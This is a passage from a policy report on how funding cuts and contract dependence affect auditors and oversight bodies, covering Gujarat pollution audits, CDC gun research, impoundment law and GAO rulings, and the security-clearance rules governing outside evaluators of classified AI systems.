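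That pattern suggests that the staff losses mattered, but three offices are too few to establish the cause. The government shutdown lasted 43 days of the six months. An office that closed throughout lost nearly a quarter of its working time, which could by itself explain a 15 percent fall in audits. President Trump had also dismissed 11 of the 13 Cabinet inspectors general, and new leaders may have chosen different work. The baseline years include the pandemic, when relief programmes gave inspectors general an unusual amount to examine. The figures may also omit some of the effect, because an audit published in early 2026 could have begun before many of the staff left.

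The averages seem to weight every department equally, so they do not show how much oversight the government lost in total. They also do not measure quality. The Partnership's count treats an audit of one facility the same as an audit of a national programme, and an office could in theory write fewer but better reports. The Partnership sees little reason to believe this happened, but nobody has yet compared the reports.

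## What the threat of a cut does to an evaluator's findings

An evaluator that expects to lose its contract over a critical report may write a milder one, which makes the cut unnecessary. Such cases are hard to find because a softened report looks just like an honest favourable one. The Pentagon's letter to MITRE and OMB's apportionment files document actual cuts, but an evaluator keeps no record of criticism it decided to leave out. The best evidence comes from other fields, where researchers could check auditors' figures against independent measurements or compare what officials did with what the law allowed.

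### What a critical report can cost

Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year, all from one agency that decides each year whether to renew its contract. The chance of renewal is 90 percent after a favourable report and 60 percent after a critical one. A critical report therefore lowers the evaluator's expected income for the next year from $3.6 million to $2.4 million, even though the agency will probably renew the contract either way.

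This calculation assumes that the evaluator knows the two probabilities, that the agency renews everything or nothing, and that only next year's income matters. It also leaves out any new business that a reputation for honesty might bring.

Now suppose that four agencies pay $1 million each, the evaluator criticises one of them, and only that agency reacts. The critical report reduces expected income by $300,000, from $3.6 million to $3.3 million. An evaluator that criticised all four in the same year would still expect to lose $1.2 million, but it would be much less likely to go out of business than an evaluator with one payer. With one payer, a critical report carries a 40 percent chance of ending all its income. If four criticised agencies decide independently, the chance that they all leave is under 3 percent. But they may not be able to decide independently. JASON had many customers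 in 2019, but one Pentagon office held the contract for all of them.

A fixed five-year award of $4 million a year removes the pressure for most of its term, because the evaluator receives $20 million whatever it finds. Under annual renewals, if a lost contract never comes back, an always favourable evaluator could expect about $16.4 million over five years and an always critical one about $9.2 million. The pressure returns when the award is about to end. If the same probabilities apply to a second five-year award, $6 million in expected income depends on the agency's opinion of the evaluator at that point. The example also assumes that the agency cannot stop paying early, although the government can end most of its contracts for convenience.

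The arithmetic gives the size of the temptation, but it cannot say how many evaluators give in to it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experiment on that question took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who takes pollution readings and sends them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

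The economists worked with the regulator to randomly assign 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities to a new system, leaving 240 in the old one. During 2009 and 2010, the economists assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the economists also tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

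Near the end of the experiment, the engineers made surprise visits to plants in the old system too. Auditors there had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The pattern was especially clear for particles in smoke, where auditors put only 7 percent of plants over the limit and the engineers found 59 percent. Auditors reported readings just below the limit for nearly three-quarters of the plants, which let them pass without looking suspiciously clean.

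False reports of compliance were about 80 percent less common in the new system. Fifteen audit firms worked in both systems in the second year, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants where it had been randomly assigned than at plants that had hired it, so the drop was not due to the new system attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued in the new system, where auditors still reported far more readings just under the particle limit than the engineers did.

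About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of that gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. They argue that those readings were probably genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, presumably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

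The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Every plant in the new system got random assignment of auditors, central payment, a higher fee and the checks together, and the sample was too small to test each change separately. Auditors may have become more honest because plants could no longer dismiss them, or because an engineer might check their work the following week.

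Some evidence suggests that the checks and bonuses mattered in their own right. Reported pollution in the new system rose about 0.26 standard deviations above its existing trend when the accuracy bonuses began. Auditors who had recently had a surprise check also became more accurate at plants that still paid them directly. Duflo and colleagues doubt that a central pool would work well alone, because plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor.

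Checking findings by repeating the measurement would be harder in AI. An engineer can go back to the same chimney and measure the same gas. A second team can rerun an AI test, but much of an evaluator's report consists of judgments about which tests to run and how worrying the results are, and there is no correct reading to compare those judgments with.

Credit ratings are closer to the hypothetical example. The economists cite a 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The gap between their ratings was larger where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. We would expect this if the risk of losing business by being candid affects findings, although the comparison was not an experiment.

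### Honest auditors in a bad market

Gujarat also provides evidence that an auditor can report honestly and stay in business. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the 17 audit firms whose accuracy could be measured under the old system. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, though only seven by a statistically significant margin. Some were close to accurate, while the worst was off by 1.5 standard deviations.

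The accurate firms stayed in business even though their clients could have hired a more lenient auditor. They may even have earned more. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of accuracy was associated with an increase in pay equal to 12 percent of the average fee, but with only 17 firms this could easily be chance. The same difference in accuracy was associated with 22 percent fewer costly penalties for the firms' client plants, and this result is less likely to be chance. The economists think that cleaner plants hire honest auditors to convince the regulator that they are clean. The head of the regulator said the agency knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

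Reputation can help auditors report honestly, but in Gujarat it supported only a few honest firms in a market where almost three in ten readings were false. It also depended on a regulator that knew which auditors to trust and could treat their clients more leniently. An evaluator of classified systems will find it harder to build such a reputation because few people outside the agency can read its reports.

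Professional norms can matter more than money. JASON gave up DARPA's funding in 2002 rather than accept the agency's candidates as members, and the Pentagon's testing office kept reporting unfavourable results in the year Hegseth cut it. But most of JASON's members were professors with other jobs. People who rely on a contract for their whole salary would find it harder to give up the funding.

### Firearm research after 1996

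The best-known US case of a budget cut changing what researchers studied concerns gun research. In 1996 Congress cut the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, by $2.6 million. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health notes that the agency had spent exactly that amount on firearm research the year before. Congress also barred the CDC from using its injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control", a clause known as the Dickey amendment after Representative Jay Dickey.

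The amendment did not ban research on guns. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury center at the time, described it as a compromise that protected the rest of the center's work (Greenberg, 2018, *Spending bill's gun research line*). Frederick Rivara, a researcher in the field, told The World (2015) that some members of Congress had first threatened to end all of the CDC's funding for injury research.

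The CDC kept funding some gun studies for a short time, but the funding fell sharply after Rosenberg lost his job in 1999. The Incidental Economist's *Why we don't know more about gun injury and death* quotes a commentary by Rivara and Arthur Kellermann, who wrote that nobody could tell exactly what the clause allowed and no federal employee would risk a career or the agency's funding to find out. David Hemenway, who directs an injury research center at Harvard, told Greenberg that the CDC avoided the subject because it expected Congress to threaten its budget again.

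These witnesses had a stake because they worked in gun research, but the official record supports them. In 2016 the CDC told a senator that the amendment allowed it to fund studies of gun injuries, yet for years it had funded very little. Its caution was understandable, because as recently as 2015 House Republicans had written in a committee report that the clause was meant to prevent spending on "gun research", a much broader restriction than the text of the law.

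Supporters of the amendment had reasons beyond disliking the results. The clause targeted publicly funded advocacy, and critics also thought the research was poor. Lott (2019), in *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, attacked a well-known study by Kellermann of 444 killings in people's homes, which linked keeping a gun at home to a higher risk of homicide. Lott told Congress that the household's own gun was the murder weapon in only eight of the cases. He added that people in danger are more likely to buy a gun, so gun ownership can go with violence without causing it. This objection is serious, but better research would answer it more usefully than less research.

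The cut's effect on research as a whole is harder to determine. In *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020) measured gun violence papers as a share of all papers in the relevant sciences. The share grew by about 18 percent a year from 1984 to 1996, then levelled off until 2002. It fell by 8.4 percent a year until 2011, more than halving, and then grew by about 20 percent a year until 2018.

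As Chien and colleagues describe the earlier research, the number of gun violence papers stayed about level between 1998 and 2012 while the scientific literature as a whole grew. Congressional Digest's starker figure, a 64 percent fall in gun violence publications over the same years, is misleading without that context. Lott found the same pattern in medical journals, where the number of firearm articles was roughly flat from 1996 to 2012 while the total number of articles rose by 133 percent, so the share about firearms fell by 57 percent. The two sides therefore largely agree on the numbers but disagree about whether flat output in one field counts as a loss when output in other fields more than doubles.

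They also disagree about the cause. Chien and colleagues suggest that the amendment's effects accumulated and that papers appear years after the grants that pay for them, which could explain why the decline began only in 2002. Lott replies that federal money paid for very little of this research in the first place. Only 3.2 percent of the medical articles he examined from 1992 to 2013 acknowledged federal funding, and the proportion did not fall after 1996. But only about 15 percent of the articles named any outside funder, so the acknowledgments may be incomplete.

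Other facts also fit poorly with a simple story about the CDC. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, kept funding gun studies after 1996 (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*). Gun homicides fell steeply in the 1990s, which may have made the subject seem less urgent. Gun research began to recover around 2011, the same year Congress extended similar limits to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Private foundations later put millions of dollars into the field.

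Congress resumed funding the research in 2020. The CDC and NIH together awarded about $150 million by 2022, and the number of publications was 86 percent higher than in 2017–2019, according to Medical Xpress (2024). Much of that increase might have happened without the federal money, because growth of 20 percent a year, the rate Chien and colleagues found for the share of papers before 2018, comes to about 75 percent over three years.

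Comparing gun violence with other causes of death has similar limits. MPR News (2017) reports a study that found gun violence received 1.6 percent of the research funding and 4.5 percent of the publications that its death toll would predict. The study shows how little the government spent, but not whether spending changed after the amendment. Lott also points out that a dollar of research may not save as many lives in one field as in another.

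The cut probably held back research on guns, though by an unknown amount. The evidence of self-censorship is much stronger, because the law allowed the CDC to fund studies that it was afraid to fund. The CDC avoided a subject, but nobody has shown that a researcher altered a result. An AI evaluator could likewise publish only honest reports but never propose the test most likely to embarrass the agency that pays it.

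### AI evaluators and the companies they test

Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on AI evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists when, why and how evaluators can be swayed as open research questions. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns what evaluators depend on, and little of it addresses whether that dependence changes their findings.

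METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, is funded by donations. Its founder, Barnes, has written, with a caveat in a footnote, that it had not accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations. But companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given it free access to their models. Epoch AI, a research group, does work for some of these companies. It discloses that it developed a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI and evaluated models for Google DeepMind in 2025. The disclosure is to Epoch's credit, but readers still cannot tell whether these relationships affected any result.

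For these evaluators, access may matter more than money. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who may examine their models and how closely, and researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator may have dozens of donors, but only one company can give it access to a particular unreleased model, so it is in much the same position as the hypothetical evaluator with a single payer.

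This dependence may be growing. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, warns that outsiders may soon be unable to verify companies' safety claims without deeper access to the models. Apollo has an interest in getting that access, but if it is right, evaluators will need more from the companies while being expected to judge them more strictly.

Some critics think evaluators already censor themselves. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by a writer who wants to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI, asserts that evaluation organisations consistently avoid mentioning that risk. If so, their silence would resemble the CDC's avoidance of gun research. The claim is one critic's impression, however, and evaluators might omit extinction for a more ordinary reason, such as wanting to write only about what their tests can measure.

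Several proposals try to protect evaluators' findings through rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors have good reason to be careful because their reputations depend almost entirely on the quality of their work. It also cites an industry standard that requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Disclosure would help readers decide how far to trust a report, but it would not have helped much in Gujarat, where the regulator already knew the plants paid their auditors.

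*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, recommending that evaluators keep full editorial control and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and payments that depend on the outcome. The rule on payments would not cover the hypothetical $4 million contract, because the agency pays the same fee whatever the report contains and reacts only when it decides whether to renew. The contract would break the rule on commercial ties if the agency had developed the system itself, but an evaluator that depends on contracts from such agencies could not follow that rule without finding other funding.

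## What the law can repair, and how quickly

Many cuts to oversight bodies are lawful, and when one is not, the remedy can easily come after the staff have found other jobs. The main law on withheld money is the Impoundment Control Act, which Congress passed in 1974 after President Richard Nixon refused to spend large sums that lawmakers had approved. A body that loses a grant or contract has to sue, and in 2025 the Supreme Court made it much harder to get the work itself restored.

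### The 1974 act, step by step

A president who wants to withhold money must first send Congress a special message that gives the amount and the reasons. GAO reviews every message and checks that the president has not labelled a cancellation as a delay. Policy alone can justify a cancellation but not a delay. If the president sends no message, GAO must report the withholding to Congress.

Recesses of more than three days do not count toward the 45-day limit on holding money proposed for cancellation, so a hold can last much longer than 45 calendar days.

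If Congress has not approved the cancellation by then and the president still holds the money, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, may sue in the federal district court in Washington. GAO must first explain the case to Congress and wait another 25 days of session. A lawsuit over a proposed cancellation therefore cannot normally start until 70 session days after the president's message. That wait is longer than the inspectors general council's closure, which lasted 48 days.

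GAO has sued under the act only once, in 1975, over housing money. President Gerald Ford's administration released the money before the court ruled.

President Trump has twice avoided this timetable by sending his message late in the fiscal year, a tactic known as a pocket rescission. His August 2025 request to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid was the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026). On 25 September 2026, he asked to cancel about $810 million for domestic programmes across 11 accounts. The fiscal year had five days left, and the House was away until after the November election.

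The administration argues that a message sent in the last 45 days of the fiscal year effectively cancels the money without a vote, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026). GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* rejected that reading within four days of the September message, as GAO had before. A Senate attempt to ban the tactic permanently had failed that January.

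Several states and groups of grant recipients sued. The quickest result came in a case that ten non-profits filed on 29 September over $56 million for housing advice. Late the next day, Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline on which the money would have expired, without deciding whether the cancellation was lawful (Hood-Nuño, 2026, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). Her order kept the money available but did not pay anyone. The government objected that a court cannot move a deadline set by Congress (Miller, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump’s efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*).

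A late request is a much greater threat to an oversight office funded by one-year money than to one with a no-year fund like the inspectors general council's.

### Two GAO rulings

GAO's rulings under the act depend on whether an agency is spending its money, not on whether the work is getting done. Two decisions from the summer of 2025 show how much this distinction matters for overseers.

GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) is about a small agency that mostly gives grants. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to shrink to the minimum the law required. The agency then ended about 1,200 competitive grants and left about 100 in place. GAO asked it twice for an explanation and got no answer, so GAO relied on public evidence, including a sworn statement by the acting director, Keith Sonderling, in a lawsuit.

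Sonderling's figures implied a cut of about $93.3 million, or 81 percent, from the $114.8 million that Congress had provided for everything except grants to state libraries. He did not plan to spend that money on other work, and the president had sent no special message, so GAO found a violation. It found another in the treatment of the state library grants. The law requires the institute to pay those, and GAO concluded that a president cannot withhold such money even with a message.

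GAO published its ruling on 16 June, 94 days after the president's order, but the ruling did not restore the money. A federal judge in Rhode Island had already ordered the institute on 13 May to reinstate staff and resume payments, in a case brought by 21 states. Even after the judge's order, the institute could make only partial payments to the states for that year because OMB had not yet apportioned the money.

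GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. The department had sent layoff notices to most staff in three offices that handle complaints about civil rights, immigration detention and immigration services. Its plan covered 311 posts, all except those of the senior executives. The department maintained that "leaner staffs" could still carry out the offices' legal duties.

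GAO found no violation. Congress had created the offices and listed their duties but had not set a minimum number of employees. The offices' money came from a lump sum of about $364 million for the secretary's offices. Congress had named an amount for each office only in an explanatory statement, which does not have the force of law. Under a 1974 GAO precedent, layoffs break the act only if the agency fails to spend the savings on something else the appropriation allows. A department budget official swore that all three offices were still spending their money and would spend all of it.

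An office could lose nearly all its staff and still spend its budget, probably in part because most of the employees were on paid administrative leave. A department can apparently comply with the Impoundment Control Act by keeping its overseers on paid leave, although other laws may forbid the layoffs. GAO noted that a separate lawsuit was challenging the layoffs and promised to update its decision if the court found relevant facts.

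The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is in a somewhat better position because it has its own appropriation. If the Pentagon did not spend the $300 million a year that Hegseth claimed to save, GAO would have a much stronger case than it had at Homeland Security.

GAO also had trouble checking what the department had told it. It would normally have used the apportionment files, but OMB had taken them offline and the department did not send its own. GAO had to rely on the official's statement and a spending report that did not separate the three offices from the rest of the account. In January 2026, months after the database had come back online, a district judge ruled that OMB was still violating the disclosure law, according to fedbudgetguy, a running chronicle of impoundment disputes.

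Both agencies ignored GAO's questions, and in both cases GAO relied heavily on testimony from lawsuits brought by others. Without those lawsuits, it would have had much less evidence.

### GAO's power to sue in late 2026

By December 2025 GAO had found eight violations by the administration, according to a letter from Representative Brendan Boyle that fedbudgetguy quotes. In October 2026 GAO found that the White House had illegally withheld more than $1 billion for education and health research. The White House says a legislative agency's findings do not bind it, and Vought has called GAO "something that shouldn't exist". The findings still give members of Congress a nonpartisan legal analysis that is useful when they write the next spending bill.

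GAO had not gone to court by mid-November 2026. In February 2025 Gene Dodaro, then comptroller general, told a House committee that he was preparing carefully in case GAO went to court, because "when I go there, I want to win". Later that year a GAO spokesperson told MeriTalk that suing remained a "last resort". Dodaro's 15-year term ended that December, as Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment* reports, and an acting head took over. In the autumn of 2026 members of both parties urged GAO to sue. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, thought an acting head was "understandably" wary of suing without direct approval from Congress.

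On 16 November President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy director for management at OMB, to lead GAO for the next 15 years. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Democrats had accused Senate Republicans of hurrying to install an ally before they lost control of Congress. Ueland's OMB post also makes him the formal chair of the inspectors general council, so at GAO he would be judging the administration that closed that council.

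The law requires a bipartisan panel to recommend at least three candidates, according to Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*. A Senate committee aide said Ueland's nomination had bypassed that process, as Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*, reports. Ueland promised to oversee the administration he had served. He said he had barely discussed the job with Vought, according to Heckman and Newhouse (2026), in *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*

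By 1 December a Senate committee had advanced Ueland's nomination. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping it out of a group vote on several nominees, so it needed a separate floor vote (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). If the Senate confirms Ueland, GAO could still sue, but he would have to decide to take his former boss to court.

### Why the choice of court matters

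In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), eight states sued after the department ended a set of teacher-training grants. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging an agency's decision. A district judge ordered the department to keep paying, but the Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the Act does not let a district judge enforce a contractual promise to pay money, and that such claims probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government.

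The majority also doubted that the states would suffer lasting harm, because the states had said they could afford to keep the programmes running and could recover the money later. A small non-profit without such reserves could truthfully say so, but it would still have sued in the wrong court.

In August 2025 the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to nearly $800 million of medical research grants in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. With Justice Amy Coney Barrett casting the deciding vote on both questions, the Court found that the district judge probably could not restore the grants but could review the internal guidance that had led the agency to end them. A researcher could therefore win a ruling that the policy was unlawful and still have to start again in another court to get paid.

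The Court of Federal Claims can award money, but it can rarely order an agency to resume a project, except in bidding disputes. A contractor must first submit its claim to the contracting officer, who has 60 days to decide or, for larger claims, to set a date for deciding. A lawsuit can then take years. Grant recipients have a further problem, because the court's judges have disagreed about whether an ordinary grant counts as a contract. The court also cannot hear a claim while the same plaintiff has the same claim pending in another court, so suing in both at once is risky.

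There is a decent case for sending these disputes to a specialist court. Most disputes over a terminated contract are about money, and the government should not have to keep buying something it no longer wants while lawyers argue about the price. But money is the smaller part of an evaluator's loss. With compensation paid two years later, the evaluation would still be unfinished and the people who were doing it would still be gone.

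*Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (September 2025) concerned money that the president had withheld before any contract existed. Aid groups had won an order requiring the administration to commit $4 billion of foreign aid before the funds expired. The Supreme Court suspended the order four days before the deadline. It held that the government had made a strong enough case, at that stage, that the Impoundment Control Act bars private groups from using the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce an appropriation. It also gave weight to the president's conduct of foreign affairs. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed to a clause in the impoundment law saying that it does not affect anyone's claims in litigation over an impoundment.

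This order gave only a preliminary view on one kind of lawsuit. It left open a different result when the money is domestic or the claim rests on the Constitution, and lawyers in the 2026 cases have relied on those differences. News reports often overstate the order by summarising it as meaning that only GAO may sue.

Some recipients have done better by alleging that the government punished them for their opinions. In January 2026 Judge Beryl Howell ordered the government to restore nearly $12 million to the American Academy of Pediatrics, because the health department had probably ended its grants out of a "retaliatory motive", according to fedbudgetguy. The non-profits in the housing case similarly allege in the National Urban League's complaint that the cancellation was punishment for past speech.

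An outside evaluator's most promising argument may be that the agency ended its contract in retaliation for speech. In 1996 the Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* that the government generally may not end a private contractor's work in retaliation for speech on public matters. But that contractor, a rubbish hauler, had criticised county officials in public, whereas an evaluator's criticism is usually in the report the agency paid for. A court might well decide that an agency can stop buying reports it dislikes. The Court also left open whether the same protection covers someone bidding for a new contract, as JASON was in 2019.

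Courts are unlikely to intervene when an agency lets a contract lapse. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review how an agency divides a lump-sum appropriation. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, observes that appropriations law as a whole is often exempt from judicial review. The Pentagon paid for JASON out of a large research budget and could spend the money on other research.

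### The council's case

Neither GAO nor a court appears to have ruled on whether OMB lawfully closed the inspectors general council. The only suit over the council's funding seems to be the one Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and two other watchdog groups filed in Maryland.

OMB's position looks weak under the Impoundment Control Act. It told the council that it had made a "policy decision", and the Act does not permit delays for policy reasons. Its best defence may be that it was reviewing the council, since GAO accepts ordinary delays that come from running a programme. But OMB's spokesperson called inspectors general corrupt and partisan, which makes that defence harder to believe.

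The groups must also show that the closure harmed them, and the foreign aid order may prevent private suits of this kind. OMB can also argue that the dispute ended when it released money. The appeals court in Washington accepted a similar argument in another case in 2026. It threw out a ruling against OMB's broad freeze on grants and loans because OMB had withdrawn the memo that ordered the freeze, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*. An agency that withholds money for seven weeks and then releases some of it may therefore never have to defend the decision.

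### Can a president refuse to spend?

Vought and OMB's general counsel, Mark Paoletta, have argued that the 1974 act is unconstitutional. In their view, an appropriation limits what the president may spend but does not oblige him to spend it. They think his executive power and his duty to carry out all the laws, both set out in the Constitution, include deciding when spending would be wasteful. They also cite Thomas Jefferson, who told Congress in 1803 that he had not spent $50,000 it had provided for gunboats because the need had passed.

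The Jefferson example is weaker than it sounds, because Congress had authorised up to 15 gunboats, which left him the choice. GAO's broader answer is that an appropriation is a law like any other, so a president who dislikes it can veto the bill but cannot sign it and then ignore part of it. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down even a law in which Congress gave the president power to cancel individual items after signing a bill. William Rehnquist, later chief justice, studied the question as a Justice Department lawyer in 1969 and concluded that "neither reason nor precedent" supported a broad constitutional power to refuse to spend.

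The Supreme Court came closest to the issue in *Train v. City of New York* (1975), when it ruled against President Nixon's withholding of money for sewage treatment. It relied on the wording of that statute, so the constitutional question is still open.

The replies to Vought are strong where Congress has ordered an agency to spend a stated sum, but weaker where it has provided a lump sum for broad purposes, which is how it pays for most outside advice. The foreign aid order suggests that judges give the president more discretion in foreign affairs, and the government would probably ask for the same discretion in defence.

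GAO's power to sue is also open to constitutional challenge. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give the comptroller general executive powers, because Congress can remove the comptroller general from office. The administration could argue that suing to enforce a law is an executive power. If it won, and the courts also barred private groups from suing, hardly anyone could enforce the Impoundment Control Act. That risk is a reasonable ground for GAO's caution, although its power to sue also protects no one if GAO never uses it.

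The table applies these rules to each lever. The last column assumes a body with a few dozen staff and two or three months of reserves.

| Lever | Is it lawful? | Who can challenge it? | How long does that take? | Can a small body survive the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress provides no money | Yes | Nobody in court; supporters must persuade Congress | At least until the next spending bill; 31 years so far for the technology office | No |
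| OMB withholds apportionment | Only for the permitted reasons and after a special message, though OMB disputes GAO's rulings | GAO; private groups only with difficulty | Three months or more for a GAO ruling; longer for a lawsuit | Only with money that OMB does not control |
| Late-year request to cancel | GAO says no; the Supreme Court has not finally decided | GAO; recipients with a constitutional claim | A day or two for an emergency order; possibly years for a final ruling | Perhaps, if a judge suspends the deadline in time |
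| Agency lets a contract lapse | Usually | Almost nobody, unless there is evidence of retaliation | JASON waited 23 months for a new Pentagon contract | Only if another customer steps in |
| Agency ends a contract early | Usually, if it pays what it owes | The contractor, mainly in the Court of Federal Claims | At least 60 days for a first decision in many cases, then often years | Rarely, and the award does not restore the work |
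| Agency ends a grant | Depends on the grant's terms and the reason | The recipient, in a court that depends on the claim | Weeks for an emergency order; often years for money | Only with reserves or other funders |
| Agency cuts staff | Often, if it still spends the money and performs its legal duties | Employees and others the cut harms; GAO if money goes unspent | GAO took 132 days to rule on Homeland Security | The office survives, but much of its capacity may not |

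## How cleared AI evaluators are paid, and how they could be cut off

An outside evaluator of classified AI needs the government's permission as well as money. If METR, a donor-funded non-profit, lost a grant, it could find another donor and go on testing the same models. But an evaluator of a classified military system could have to return its evidence if it lost its only government contract, even if it had plenty of money.

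### How an outside team gets access

The security rules for US government contractors are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* covers what is usually called a facility clearance, the government's finding that an organisation may have access to classified information. An organisation cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the organisation must need the access to meet a legitimate government requirement.

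An evaluator therefore cannot start checking a weapon unless someone in the government or the defence industry wants the check. A cleared defence company could sponsor a team to test the company's own product, but it would then be choosing its examiner, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did.

The government requirement is normally a contract, although the rule also mentions agreements, and a sponsor may act as early as the bidding stage. Payment is not strictly required, so an evaluator with its own money might in principle get a clearance through an unpaid agreement if an agency wanted its help.

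The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles these cases for the Pentagon. To qualify, an organisation must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of integrity. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats all need clearances of their own. It cannot qualify if foreign owners or backers have too much influence over it. Apollo Research, which began in London, could qualify only through an American entity.

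The evaluator's staff need personal clearances too. According to *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, an article on a recruitment site for cleared workers, only the employer can start the process, and only for people whose access is essential to a classified contract. An AI researcher therefore cannot get a clearance before finding a job that requires one.

A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to read a particular file. The definitions in the same rules, also on eCFR, require an authorised person to have signed a nondisclosure agreement and to have a "need-to-know". The person who holds the information judges whether someone else needs it for their work. When an evaluator asks for information, that person will often be an official in the programme under test. A team with top-secret clearances could therefore be denied records of a targeting system's earlier failures while testing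 that system.

The team also needs somewhere to do classified work. The security agency approves storage of classified material separately from the facility clearance, so an evaluator with only the clearance has to use rooms that belong to the government or another contractor. MITRE provided such rooms for the JASON scientists. An AI evaluator also needs approved computers powerful enough to run the model, which makes its facilities more expensive.

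Outsiders can hardly tell which AI evaluators have security clearances, because the rules forbid contractors to use their clearances in advertising. Job advertisements are an exception, so they may be the best public evidence.

A narrower kind of clearance covers only a single contract, agreement or circumstance. The agency that wants it must describe a compelling need and formally accept the risk. This clearance could suit a one-off test of an AI system. But the security agency will confirm it only to the agency that requested it, so it does little to help the evaluator find a second customer.

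### What ends with the contract

When the contract expires, an evaluator's need-to-know ends first, because it depends on the task. Its staff may still hold clearances the next day, but they no longer have a reason to see the files.

The facility clearance lasts until the security agency ends it. After consulting the contracting agencies concerned, the security agency may end it because the organisation no longer needs access, without finding that the evaluator did anything wrong. An evaluator with another classified contract can keep its clearance, so having several customers protects its access as well as its income.

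Once the clearance ends, the organisation must return all its classified material or dispose of it as the security agency instructs. For an evaluator, that would presumably include test results, working notes and unfinished drafts. Staff would remember their findings, but their nondisclosure agreements would still bind them and they would have no records to support a complaint to Congress. The organisation's approval to store classified material also becomes useless, because it depends on a clearance and a government requirement.

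The staff lose their access when they lose their employer. Another cleared employer can sponsor them, and people who understand both AI and classified work probably get offers quickly, which would make the team harder to reassemble.

The security agency can also invalidate a clearance without ending it. The evaluator may continue its existing classified contracts if the customer agrees, but may not bid for new ones. For an organisation that depends on one-year contracts, a long invalidation would have much the same effect as a termination.

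These rules sensibly limit the risk of leaks. Every additional person who knows a secret might reveal it, and a clearance that nobody needs adds risk without any benefit. The rules also limit retaliation to some extent, because the grounds for revoking a clearance are failures to protect information or follow the security requirements, not critical reports. But an agency that dislikes a report can instead decline to renew the contract, which removes the evaluator's need for access.

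It is unclear how long rebuilding would take, because DCSA publishes no processing time. Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, on the same recruitment site, reports that the agency handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and was returning 67 percent of them as incomplete in December 2025. The first forms are due by day 20, but the agency told applicants it was "unable to provide a timeline" for the whole process.

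A returning evaluator must first find a new sponsor, which could easily take longer than the paperwork. Nobody seems to have measured the full delay for an AI evaluator. JASON's 23-month wait for a new Pentagon contract is a poor guide, because the nuclear weapons agency kept the group working in the meantime and MITRE had plenty of other classified business. A small evaluator with one customer would have neither advantage.

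### The testing center at NIST

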